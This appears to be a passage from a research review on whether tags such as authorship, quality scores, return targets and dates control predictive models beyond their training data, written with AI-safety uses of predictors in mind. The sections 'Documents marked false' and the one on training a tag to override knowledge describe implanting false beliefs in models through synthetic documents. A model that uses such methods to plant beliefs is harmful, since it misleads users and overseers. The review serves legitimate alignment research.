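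Zhang and colleagues generated synthetic pairs during training. For each real pair, the model translated the target sentence into a randomly chosen language and then learned to translate the result back. This raised the share of output in the right language from 36% to 86% and BLEU from 4.0 to 10.1. The method took only a few thousand steps but lowered BLEU by about half a point on translation from and into English.

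*Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation* (2021) added a different task, restoring damaged sentences. A model trained only on German to English and English to French failed at German to French, but with the extra task it scored 31.1 BLEU. Contrastive decoding changes how the model generates text, not how it trains, so a later section covers it with the guidance methods.

Synthetic pairs help here because people do translate French into German. Synthetic examples of superhuman work tagged as human would again be falsely labeled.

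### Where the errors go

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained a network on English paired with ten other languages and tested all 90 directions between those ten. On average, 29% of the translations were in the wrong language, and for Turkish to Gujarati it was 95%. Of the wrong-language translations, 77% were in English and another 15% were copies of the input. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found a similar pattern in 12 zero-shot directions, where only 1.1% of the wrong-language cases were in a language other than English or the source language, close to the language detector's error rate of 0.81%.

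When a model doesn't follow the language tag, its output is mostly either in the language that the training data paired with that input or in the language of the input. A model that doesn't follow a human-authorship tag would similarly either revert to the AI style that usually accompanies the quality score or continue in the style of the user's opening paragraph.

Scarce data explains only part of the problem. Translations between two languages with little data went wrong 50% of the time, but translations between two with plenty still went wrong 27% of the time, more often than when only one of the languages had little data. Chen and colleagues compared how the network represented the same French sentences under different language tags. For most target languages the representations were mixed together, so the half of the network that writes the output received little information about which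 language to use. That half had written English far more often than any other language, and it usually wrote English here too.

Chen and colleagues also found more errors between languages that share more of their tokens. Giving each language its own output tokens cut the error rate from 29% to 5%, but it increased the network's size from 308 to 515 million parameters. Separate tokens on both the input and the output side raised the error rate to 84%. They think this network learned to match input languages to output languages and ignored the tag. Their final method splits only the most heavily shared tokens. It brought the error rate to 8% without making the network larger or worsening translation in the trained directions, and it raised zero-shot BLEU by 1.9 points.

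The 84% result suggests a risk for authorship tags, because a tag is less useful to a network when the rest of the input already makes the usual output obvious. This could happen with AI documents that have conspicuous formatting or stock phrases, which a network can recognise and use to predict the rest of the text without the tag.

The position of the tag also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation* (2022) treats a single target-language tag on the input as a strong baseline, and compares it with a source tag on the input plus a target tag at the start of the output. *LCS* (2024), which proposes another tagging scheme, notes that it is still unclear why such arrangements perform differently. It also cites noisy training data as a cause of wrong-language output. Some of that noise may be mislabelled documents, in which the target sentence is in the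 wrong language. If so, part of what looks like a shortcut could be a correct inference from bad labels.

### Learning which labels to trust

A language tag is nearly always right, so these experiments can't show whether a network trusts a tag according to how often it has been right. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two tags, both random six-character strings, so the network could not get their meaning from English.

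The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about the aliases. For example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" might be "Queen". Separate documents linked each alias to a name, and each definition began with one of the two tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, such as one linking "xyz" to Cleopatra, while those with the unreliable tag never did. The model could learn the difference between the tags only by comparing documents.

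In a second stage, the model was trained on definitions of new aliases, each with one of the two tags, but on no questions about them. When asked about the new aliases, it answered better for those with the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it had learned to do so in the first stage.

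Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made the tags less reliable. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition agreed with the answers. The better the tags predicted agreement, the more the model relied on them. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. A tag that is right 95% of the time provides only 2.9 nats of evidence, which several answers contradicting the definition should easily outweigh. The model probably gave the tag more weight than an ideal reader would, the opposite of the translators' mistake.

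Another result suggests that the model had mainly learned to distrust the unreliable tag. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduced a tag the model had never seen, it was better at naming the people behind aliases with the new tag than behind aliases with the reliable one. They can't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they trained on both stages together.

The effect appeared in models with a billion parameters or more and grew with model size. It required the name to come last in the definition. It weakened as the researchers increased the number of examples per training step, although the models then learned less of everything. The researchers also reproduced it in a small network trained from scratch and in an image classifier. They list their use of only artificial data as a limitation.

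For authorship tags, it matters most that this trust affects what the network learns in training, not how it reads a prompt. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definitions directly before the questions, the effect disappeared. In the standard setup, a simple classifier also couldn't tell from the network's activations which tag an alias had come with, so the network probably wasn't looking up the tag when it answered. If human documents agree with one another more often than AI documents do, a network might absorb more from text with the human tag, but it wouldn't necessarily follow that tag when a user asks for something new.

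### Documents marked false

A label on a training document also doesn't reliably stop a network from learning the content. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implants false facts in language models by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents that treat the facts as true. In one variation, every document began with a sentence stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer, but fine-tuning on the documents still increased their belief in the false facts. The disclaimer weakened the implanted belief only when the fact was egregiously false.

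The researchers suggest that the models either don't use their ability to spot the disclaimer during training, or understand that the text is false and learn its claims anyway. This is less surprising given that a network lowers its loss by predicting the document's words, which is easier once it has learned what the document claims. It could learn to expect those claims only after a disclaimer, but it can lower its loss on these documents without keeping the claims separate from everything else it knows.

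Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned a model on definitions that used "is" and "is not" instead of the random strings. The model was better at naming the people defined with "is", but it did no better on questions about those people, such as which country they lived in.

By contrast, the "good" and "bad" tokens of Korbak and colleagues kept insults out of the output even though the network had trained on plenty of them. Tags may separate writing styles more easily than they separate claims about the world. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in model size and training method, but it matters for Hubinger and colleagues' proposal. If a malign AI's documents carry correct AI tags, a user who asks for human research might still get the AI's claims in a human style.

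Developers can also train a tag specifically to override a model's existing knowledge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about many facts, with each document's fact inside a special tag at the top. The aim was for the models to believe any false fact a user placed in that tag, including facts they had never trained on. Belief kept rising with the number of training facts, which fits the earlier finding that controls generalise better after training on more combinations. On some tests, the method worked almost as well as fine-tuning on each fact separately, but on others it fell short.

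## What happens when more quality is requested than the data contain?

If the only superb documents in a corpus were written by AI, superb human work is a combination the model never saw in training. A user can also request a quality score higher than that of any document in the corpus. Researchers who train programs to play games or control robots have worked on this second problem for years, because they often have recordings of mediocre performances and want a better one.

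### Learning from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards, such as points in a game. The total is its *return*. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Return-conditioned learning labels each recording with its return and trains a network to predict the next action from the situation and the label. The user then requests a high return by setting the label to a high value.

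Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, did this with the same kind of network that GPT models use. Each recording becomes a sequence

$$(\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \dots)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\hat{R}_t$ is the reward still to come. At test time the user picks the first $\hat{R}$ and subtracts each reward as the agent earns it. If the user asks for 90 points and the agent scores 10, the next label is 80. The label works like a control code that is updated as the document goes on.

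The returns the agent achieved correlated highly with the returns requested, and matched them almost perfectly on the video game Pong and two simulated robots. On Seaquest, another video game, requesting higher returns could push the agent above the best recording, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the method is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

The Seaquest recordings were very weak, though. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer 100, the agent averaged 2.5, and a network that imitated the recordings without any labels averaged 2.1. Outscoring such data falls far short of outscoring the best human. On Qbert, where the target was also about five times the best recorded return, the agent averaged 15.4 and the unlabelled imitator 17.3, a difference well within the noise.

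Much of the label's effect may come from picking out the good recordings. Chen and colleagues also trained an imitator on only the best 10% of the recordings, ranked by return. It averaged 56.7 across eight sets of simulated-robot recordings, compared with 56.1 for Decision Transformer.

### Above the best score on record

A return label doesn't always give precise control over performance, even inside the range of the data. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) replaced the transformer with a much simpler network. One of their datasets mixed recordings of a mediocre walking robot and an expert one. Asking for a return of 100, the level of an expert, produced 70, while asking for 110 produced 105. The network could imitate either group but nothing in between, and they had to tune the target separately for each task.

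Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) studied higher targets in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Typically, the achieved return follows the target up to about the best return in the data, then drops sharply. They gave both methods expert-level targets, mostly after training on recordings well below that level. The table shows some of the scores, where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert. "Medium" recordings come from an agent about a third as good as an expert, and "replay" recordings are everything an agent did while learning to reach that medium level.

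| Recordings | RvS | RvS with fix | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Walker, replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

On the HalfCheetah replay recordings, RvS did slightly worse than random play, although the same network could have imitated the better recordings. Decision Transformer never collapsed like this. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it ignored labels it hadn't been trained on, which it could do because the label is a separate token. RvS takes the label and the situation as a single input. When they combined the two in Decision Transformer, its performance also fell quickly for targets beyond the data.

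So a model that handles an impossible request well may be ignoring it. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally make such requests, setting the first label above the theoretical maximum return to push the network towards better actions. A language model might also ignore a quality score it never saw in training, and nothing guarantees that it would still follow the human tag.

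The fix in the table shows the network the high-return recordings more often. It also takes the best 5% or so of the recordings, raises their labels to random values at or above the dataset's maximum, and trains the network to produce the same actions as before. The network learns to respond to requests for returns above the maximum by acting as it would for the best recordings. This makes such requests safe, but it doesn't achieve the requested returns, and Nguyen and colleagues say it is an open question whether anything can.

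A developer could do the same with text by giving the best human documents inflated quality scores. A request for superhuman work by a human would then produce the best human work. The authorship tags would stay true, but the scores would be false, which Hubinger and colleagues would dislike.

### When a high score means luck

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what the method does with unlimited data and a perfect network. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be how often the recordings take action $a$ in situation $s$. If the user asks for return $g$, the agent chooses actions with probability

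$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule again, with actions in place of authors. It favours the actions that most often preceded the return $g$ in the recordings, which aren't always the best ones.

In one of their examples, the first action always pays 0.99. The second pays 1 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. (I have set their small probability to 1% here and below.)

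Only the second action ever gives a reward of exactly 1, so an agent asked for 1 always takes it and averages 0.01. Raising the request from 0.99 to 1 therefore loses nearly all of the agent's average reward.

In another example, no target makes the agent take the good action reliably. The good action gives a reward of 1 in 99% of cases but appears in only 1% of the recordings. The bad action gives a reward of 1 in 1% of cases and appears in the other 99%. Half of the recordings with a reward of 1 therefore contain the bad action, so an agent asked for a reward of 1 takes the good action only half the time. The earlier authorship calculation has the same structure, with a few exceptional human documents mixed with a great many ordinary documents that had the wrong score.

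Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the agent can fall short of the target:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, $\alpha$ is the share of recordings with the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps, each of which pays at most 1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and 1% of the recordings have the requested return, the return on a one-step task falls short of the request by at most about 0.1. For ten steps the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10. If no recording has the requested return, $\alpha$ is zero and there is no bound.

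Without any randomness, enough data and a suitable target lead to the best behaviour, but the amount of data needed can be enormous. Suppose that a better route gives 1 point for each correct move, and the recordings make the correct move one time in ten. A worse route gives half a point, and the recordings make its correct move half the time. Among the recordings that scored 3 points, about 94% took the worse route, because six easy moves in a row are more likely than three hard ones. Only a score too high for the worse route shows that a recording took the better one. In a task of 20 moves, that means more than 10 points, and at most about one recording in 10 billion scores that high.

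The way rewards are assigned can make it easier to exceed the quality in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving around a plane towards a goal. Return-conditioned methods did well when the reward grew steadily as the point got closer. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, so that hardly any recording had a positive return, these methods never learned to get a positive return. A quality score with many levels might help a language model in a similar way, provided that going from very good to superhuman work takes the same kind of change as going from good to very good.

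### Joining the good parts of different attempts

A more hopeful possibility is that a network combines the best parts of several mediocre recordings into something better than any of them, which researchers call stitching. For text, this would mean combining one author's argument with another's evidence in a single document.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) constructs a small case where requesting a higher return than the data contain fails. Two actions are possible at the start, and each is followed by a return of 1 somewhere in the data. The best possible return is 2, but no recording reaches it, so a network asked for 2 uses what it learned about 1. Both actions were followed by a return of 1 equally often, so the network picks between them at random.

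Chen and colleagues had more success finding the shortest path through a network of 20 points. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks, and 15.8% of the paths it generated were new, joined from pieces of worse walks. In this experiment the model also predicted which returns were achievable from each point, and they weighted those predictions heavily towards short paths. Requesting the best return the model predicts is achievable, and updating the request at every step, is probably much safer than choosing a number in advance.

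Stitching still uses only pieces already in the data. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) tested whether Decision Transformer could find good actions missing from the data and reports that its ability to do so is limited. Methods that could find such actions used a separate estimate of each action's value.

### Language models with reward labels

Text generators can use the same method. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes scoring each reply in a set of conversations and dividing the scores into a fixed number of bins, each with its own token. The model learns to predict the reply from the conversation and the token, and users always ask for the top bin. With two bins, this is the same idea as Korbak and colleagues' good and bad tokens.

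Bins prevent out-of-range requests because no token exists for anything above the top bin. But the top bin, like the good token, doesn't single out the best examples. The paper also notes that the method, like training on the best replies, has the theoretical drawback of needing data with high-scoring examples that start from the situation at hand.

Adding a second label makes such examples scarcer. If 1% of documents are in the top bin for clarity and 1% are in the top bin for originality, and the two qualities are independent, one document in 10,000 is in both. The share is smaller if clear documents tend to be unoriginal, and zero if one quality excludes the other. The $\alpha$ in the bound above shrinks accordingly.

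For a human tag with a superhuman score, $\alpha$ may not be exactly zero, but most of the few such examples would be AI documents wrongly tagged as human, as in the earlier calculation.

### When the top scores are the scorer's mistakes

Software usually scores the documents for quality, and it makes mistakes. How much these mistakes matter at the top of the scale depends on what kind they are.

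Suppose quality is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average document, and the scorer's error is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best guess of a document's quality is then 0.8 times its score. A document with a score of 5 probably has a quality of about 4, but a higher score always means better work on average.

Now suppose the scorer also wrongly adds 8 points to one document in 10,000, whatever its quality, because of something such as a long list of references. The table shows a corpus of a million documents.

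| Score of at least | Documents that earned it | Documents with the fault | Share with the fault | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36,800 | 100 | 0.3% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3,650 | 100 | 3% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 173 | 100 | 37% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 100 | 96% | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 96 | over 99.9% | 0.1 |

The average quality rises until the requested score is about 3, then falls almost to that of an ordinary document, because the number of excellent documents shrinks very quickly as the score increases while the number of faulty scores hardly changes. If someone requested the highest possible score, even a perfect predictor of this corpus would produce average work with a lot of references.

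This happens at a lower score when the request includes a human tag. Suppose the table describes the human documents, and that AI documents are on average 2 standard deviations better. Scoring errors then account for 37% of the human documents with a score of 4, but only 0.3% of the AI ones. The AI documents reach 37% at a score of 6. So even if every authorship tag is correct, there is a range of scores at which a request for AI work succeeds but the same request for human work mostly returns the scorer's errors. The model's failure there would come only from the scores, though it would look as if the model had learned that humans can't do so well.

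Randomness in an environment has the same effect as a faulty scorer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when outcomes are random, conditioning on a high return selects actions with a small chance of a very high payoff over actions with a high average payoff.

### Chess ratings

Chess comes closest to a real test, because game records include the players' names and ratings, and a rating sums up many results. *Giraffe* (2015) describes the rating scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 75% in games between them. Someone who has just learned the rules is rated about 1000, Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, was rated 2853 in September 2015, and the best chess programs were rated an estimated 3200 or more. The estimate for programs is rough because humans and programs have played few official games against each other.

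Several models predict the move that a human of a given rating would make. The Maia project, which *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced, sorted games into bands of 100 rating points and measured how often a model chose the same move as the player. Later models take the rating as an input, and how they represent it determines what a user can ask for:

- *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2, which has 11 rating categories, the highest of which is "at least 2000". It puts a good club player and the world champion in the same category, so nobody can ask it for 2900, let alone 3300.
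- Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), has one learned code for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and it blends the two for the ratings between. Its developers wanted nearby ratings to have similar codes, and there were too few games at each exact rating to learn a code for every one.
- *Chessformer* (2026) also conditions on both players' ratings with learned codes that it attaches to every square of the board. It puts the strongest humans at about 3000.

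Allie's scheme could in principle encode ratings above its range. A rating of 3300 would be 1.12 times the strong code minus 0.12 times the weak one. No training game had such a code, so Allie might play better, or it might collapse as RvS did.

The requested rating may also have little effect on a model's output. *ChessGPT* (2023) prompted a language model trained on chess for moves at different ratings, up to a band of 2700 to 3000, and the quality of the moves hardly changed. The paper suggests that the model may have learned an average style of play for all ratings. If so, a request for 3300 would probably produce the same moves as a request for 1800.

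The moves are also evidence of a player's strength. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained a simple classifier on a chess model's internal activations to estimate the white player's rating from the game so far. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a classifier on an untrained network. Most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, which made guessing easy, so the paper also tested whether the classifier could separate players below 1550 from those above 2050. It hypothesises that the network's estimate of a player's skill influences the move it selects. A user who typed a rating of 3300 above a game full of beginners' mistakes would give such a network conflicting evidence of the player's skill.

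Some researchers have prompted a language model with a rating slightly higher than any human's on record. *UniMaia* (2026) uses a prompt from earlier work that lists Carlsen as White with a rating of 2900 and Garry Kasparov, a former champion, as Black with 2800. Carlsen's listed rating is only 47 points above the one he had in 2015, and the prompt is meant to get strong moves out of the model, not to test whether those moves are still human.

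No one seems to have published a trial that asks a rating-conditioned chess model for a rating far above any human's, although one may exist. In such a trial, the model's strength would be easy to check by playing it against engines. But the Maia measure, agreement with the moves that humans of that rating played, can't be used at 3300 because no human games exist at that rating.

### How an imitator can beat its teachers

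A model can also play better than the people it learned from without any request for higher quality. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the website Lichess between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The training data included moves and results but no ratings, so nobody could ask the models for a stronger player.

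The important setting was the temperature, $\tau$, which controls how often a model chooses unlikely moves. The program raises each move's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model plays moves as often as it predicts people would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position and the others spread evenly over six mistakes, 10% each. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, which here is the best one even though most players missed it.

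Zhang and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator of a group of equally represented teachers can't beat the best of them, because it plays like their average. At a temperature near 0, it can. Their 1000 and 1300 models reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, estimated from 300 games against a chess engine at three strengths. The low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but the improvement was concentrated in a few positions, with gains of over 5 points in some. The model chose the engine's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

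The 1500 model didn't beat its teachers. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger groups of players varied their moves less in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 isn't like a 2000 who makes random errors. If that is right, averaging helps least when a user wants superhuman work, because the best teachers have the fewest random errors to remove.

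Voting also can't fix errors that the teachers share. If 60% of players fall for the same trap and 40% see the right move, a model that imitates them at a temperature near 0 falls for the trap every time, and does worse than at a temperature of 1. If nobody in the data found the right move, voting can't produce it. Zhang and colleagues say that their results offer no evidence that a model could produce solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

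Sampling at a low temperature gives a predictor with a human tag a modest improvement that doesn't involve an AI author. The output could be better than any single person's because it has fewer slips. This is roughly what a group of careful people checking each other would produce, and Hubinger and colleagues count such a group as human. An experimenter who finds that text under the human tag beats every human document in the corpus should therefore repeat the test at a temperature of 1 before deciding that the tag has failed. Low temperatures are less useful for long texts than for chess moves because they make language models repeat themselves, though Zhang and colleagues found that they improved short answers to reading-comprehension questions.

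### Telling a model that it is an expert

Most users have no quality tags, so they describe the writer instead, for example by telling a chatbot that it is an experienced physicist. This request stays within the training data, which contain plenty of text by physicists. If it doesn't improve the answers, there is little reason to expect that asking for an author better than any physicist will.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested these prompts on instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, every version of the expert prompt lowered the share of correct answers. The shortest version lowered it least, to 68.0%. Accuracy fell in all four subject groups.

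On MT-Bench, which grades a model's open-ended answers, detailed personas helped in five of eight categories. Scores rose by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science and engineering, but fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. According to the paper, personas harm the abilities a model acquires in pretraining, such as recalling facts, and help with others.

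Perhaps the expert prompt mostly changes how the answer is written. If a model is already tuned to answer correctly, the prompt brings out no extra knowledge, and sounding like an expert becomes another requirement for the answer to meet. People who announce their expertise in ordinary web text may also not be especially reliable. The first explanation wouldn't apply to a model without instruction tuning, which aims for a correct answer only when the context makes one likely. A description of the author could then matter much more, so these results are little evidence of how a pure predictor would respond to the same prompt.

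## What does a model make of a future date?

A user who wants better research than any yet written can ask for a later date instead of a higher score. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of asking a predictor what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in 2050. An accurate prediction would give the user decades of future research now. Any date after the training data ends is out of range, like a quality score above any in the corpus. But people or machines will write documents in 2050, so the request has a right answer, even though nobody can check it yet.

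A predictor could treat such a date in several ways.

| Reading of the date | What the predictor would then write |
|---|---|
| Forecast: the document really comes from that year | Its best guess at what authors will write by then |
| Pretence: a present-day author claims the date | Science fiction, a parody or a planning scenario |
| Mistake: the date is wrong | Ordinary text from the training years |

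If the date is part of the text, the obvious reading is that the writer is pretending, because the web is full of stories set in the future. But a careful collector tags documents by when they were written, so a 1990 novel about 2040 gets the tag 1990, and any document tagged 2040 has the wrong date. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents ends in 2025 and the collector got one date in a million wrong. Perhaps five of the 1,000 wrong dates are 2040, because someone swapped the digits of 2004. A perfect predictor of that corpus would respond to the tag 2040 with ordinary text from 2004.

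A model given a future date produces a forecast only if it treats its training corpus as part of a collection that could continue. Hubinger and colleagues think this is plausible, because training data come from many different dates, the model can't infer exactly when collection stopped, and developers do fine-tune old models on newer text. But a model that learns a strict end date may be unable to forecast. Their best guess in 2023 was that models given a future date mostly wrote about an altered present.

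### Years inside the training data

Date conditions clearly work for years that the training data cover. As described earlier, when Keskar and colleagues changed only the year in an invented CNN address, the "us-president" in the address became Bush, Obama or Trump in the generated text. Another invented address, for an interview with George Clooney on 20 September 2018, produced a page with that date and the correct weekday, Thursday. The training data probably included other pages from that week, but they can't have included any from 2040.

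Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested a date tag more systematically in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They further trained T5, a Google model that fills in blanks in text, on a million news articles from each year between 2010 and 2018. They blanked out names and dates and put a tag such as "year: 2014" before each sentence. Only 2.1% of the sentences mentioned their year of publication, so the tag usually gave the model information that the sentence didn't state.

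The researchers compared this tagged model with one trained on the same sentences without tags, and with nine separate models, one for each year. The questions asked about facts that change, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club, which was Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. The scores, out of 100, measure word overlap with the right answer.

| | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Facts, 2010–18 | Facts, 2019–20 |
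|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Date tag | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The untagged model often gave the most newsworthy answer from the whole period. When asked who was mayor of New York City in 2016, it named Michael Bloomberg, while the tagged model named Bill de Blasio.

### The first years after the data end

The tag also helped for 2019 and 2020, which the models hadn't trained on. The tagged model was better at carrying the 2018 answer forward, not at forecasting. Dhingra and colleagues checked the answers and found that no model predicted a fact that changed after 2018.

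The model did learn something about change, though. Dhingra and colleagues took questions that it had answered correctly for 2018 and raised the year in the tag step by step to 2029. The model's confidence in the old answer fell, and it fell faster for facts that had changed before. They also wrote 86 questions about the future, some about facts that change often, such as the location of the NBA All-Star Game, and others about facts that rarely change, such as the location of the Space Needle. Until 2022, the tagged model's uncertainty grew quickly for the first kind and hardly at all for the second. After that, it became less certain even about landmarks. So the model extrapolated sensibly for about four years, and it did this by keeping its 2018 answers with less confidence.

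A model can do better if its developers build it to forecast. In *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, Li and Flanigan (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on abstracts of language-processing papers from 2003 to 2019 and tested it on those from 2021. Instead of using a date tag, they added a second network that tracked how each word's use had changed from year to year and adjusted its probability accordingly. The model's perplexity was 19.8, compared with 21.1 for the best model without this information (lower is better).

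This is a real but modest forecast of which words will be in fashion. A user who asks for the research of 2050 wants its discoveries, and Li and Flanigan acknowledge that nobody can predict serendipitous discoveries from old text. One sample abstract from their best model proposes clustering with word embeddings, which were not new by 2021.

### Does the text treat the future date as the present?

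Hubinger and colleagues informally investigated which reading GPT-3.5 followed, using the authenticity test mentioned earlier. The version they used, text-davinci-002 from 2022, often rejected newspaper articles dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same article with an earlier date. This suggests pretence, but the pattern was uneven, since the model could reject an article dated 2050 and then accept the same article dated 2100.

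They also noticed that when GPT-3.5 wrote a text from the future, it tended to use "today" to mean the actual present. An earlier draft of their paper included a sample in which a future date seemed to improve an article about alignment. They removed it after these tests because the effect wasn't clearly real. They only weakly believe that the model treated text from the future as fiction.

That model is now very old, and there doesn't seem to be a published repeat of the test on a newer one. The closest recent evidence comes from van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and looked at the tense of the next verb, since "was" implies that 1960 is in the past. A model's implied current year is the first year for which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones. For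 13 models without fine-tuning, this year was on average only 0.85 years away from the true end of the training data.

Then they told fine-tuned models, in a prompt, that the current year was some target between 1900 and 2250. They checked whether the models gave that year when asked, and whether their verb tenses also shifted to match it.

| Model | Stated year matches the target | Year implied by the verbs matches |
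|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

The figures in the last column may be a little harsh, because an implied year that is off by one counts as a failure. Still, the smaller Qwen model always gave the right year but almost never wrote as if from that year. If a user put 2041 at the top of a page, such a model could easily continue with "In 2035 there will be", as a present-day author would.

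Changing the training data moved the year implied by the model's verbs further, but unevenly. The researchers added a constant to every number between 1000 and 9999 in the fine-tuning data of a small model, OLMo2-1B. With a target of 2041, its verbs implied 2040, and with 2058 they implied 2050. With 2005 they stayed at 2020, and with 2223 they went back to 2022. Perhaps moving a model forward a few decades is easier than moving it backward, because pretraining includes a great deal of text that treats 2005 as past and very little that places 2041 in the past or the future.

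A date tag on every pretraining document might work better than a prompt. Pages tagged 2009 would describe the events of 2010 in the future tense and pages tagged 2012 would describe them in the past tense, so a network could learn to compare the year in the text with the year in the tag. Using years from 1000 to 4000, Van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the activations of a larger OLMo2 model that largely determines the tense. This suggests that networks represent years in a way that extends beyond the dates in their data. Correct tenses would make a document tagged 2041 sound right but wouldn't supply its content.

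### Asking for an earlier year

An early date can rule out an AI author almost completely, as the chess example showed, so a user might prefer to give the document a past date. However, the network was trained on text about what happened afterwards.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models to behave as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. This worked for about 82.5% of direct questions about facts and 70% of questions about the older meanings of words, but only 19.2% of questions in which a later event mattered indirectly. For example, a model that knows nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but models that had read about the pandemic tended to answer 2021.

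Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3%, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in this way, on 15.2%. But more reasoning doesn't always help. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, used the same questions and found that telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the reasoning brings up the facts the model should ignore. They raised GPT-4o's success to 66.4% with a prompt that makes the model first restate its cutoff, then recall relevant facts with their years, and only then answer.

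These percentages depend heavily on the test. With the same prompt and similar scoring, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of the indirect questions in Gao and colleagues' study and 56.7% in Asai and colleagues' study. The later study kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff, which probably explains part of the difference. Asai and colleagues also asked whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. Their prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B's success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer under these cutoffs is always "no", so a model that became more inclined to say no would score just as well.

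A correct answer needs a careful definition. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) trains models on critiques of answers that reveal facts from after the cutoff. Its rules allow an answer to say that an event was planned or announced before the cutoff, but not that it took place.

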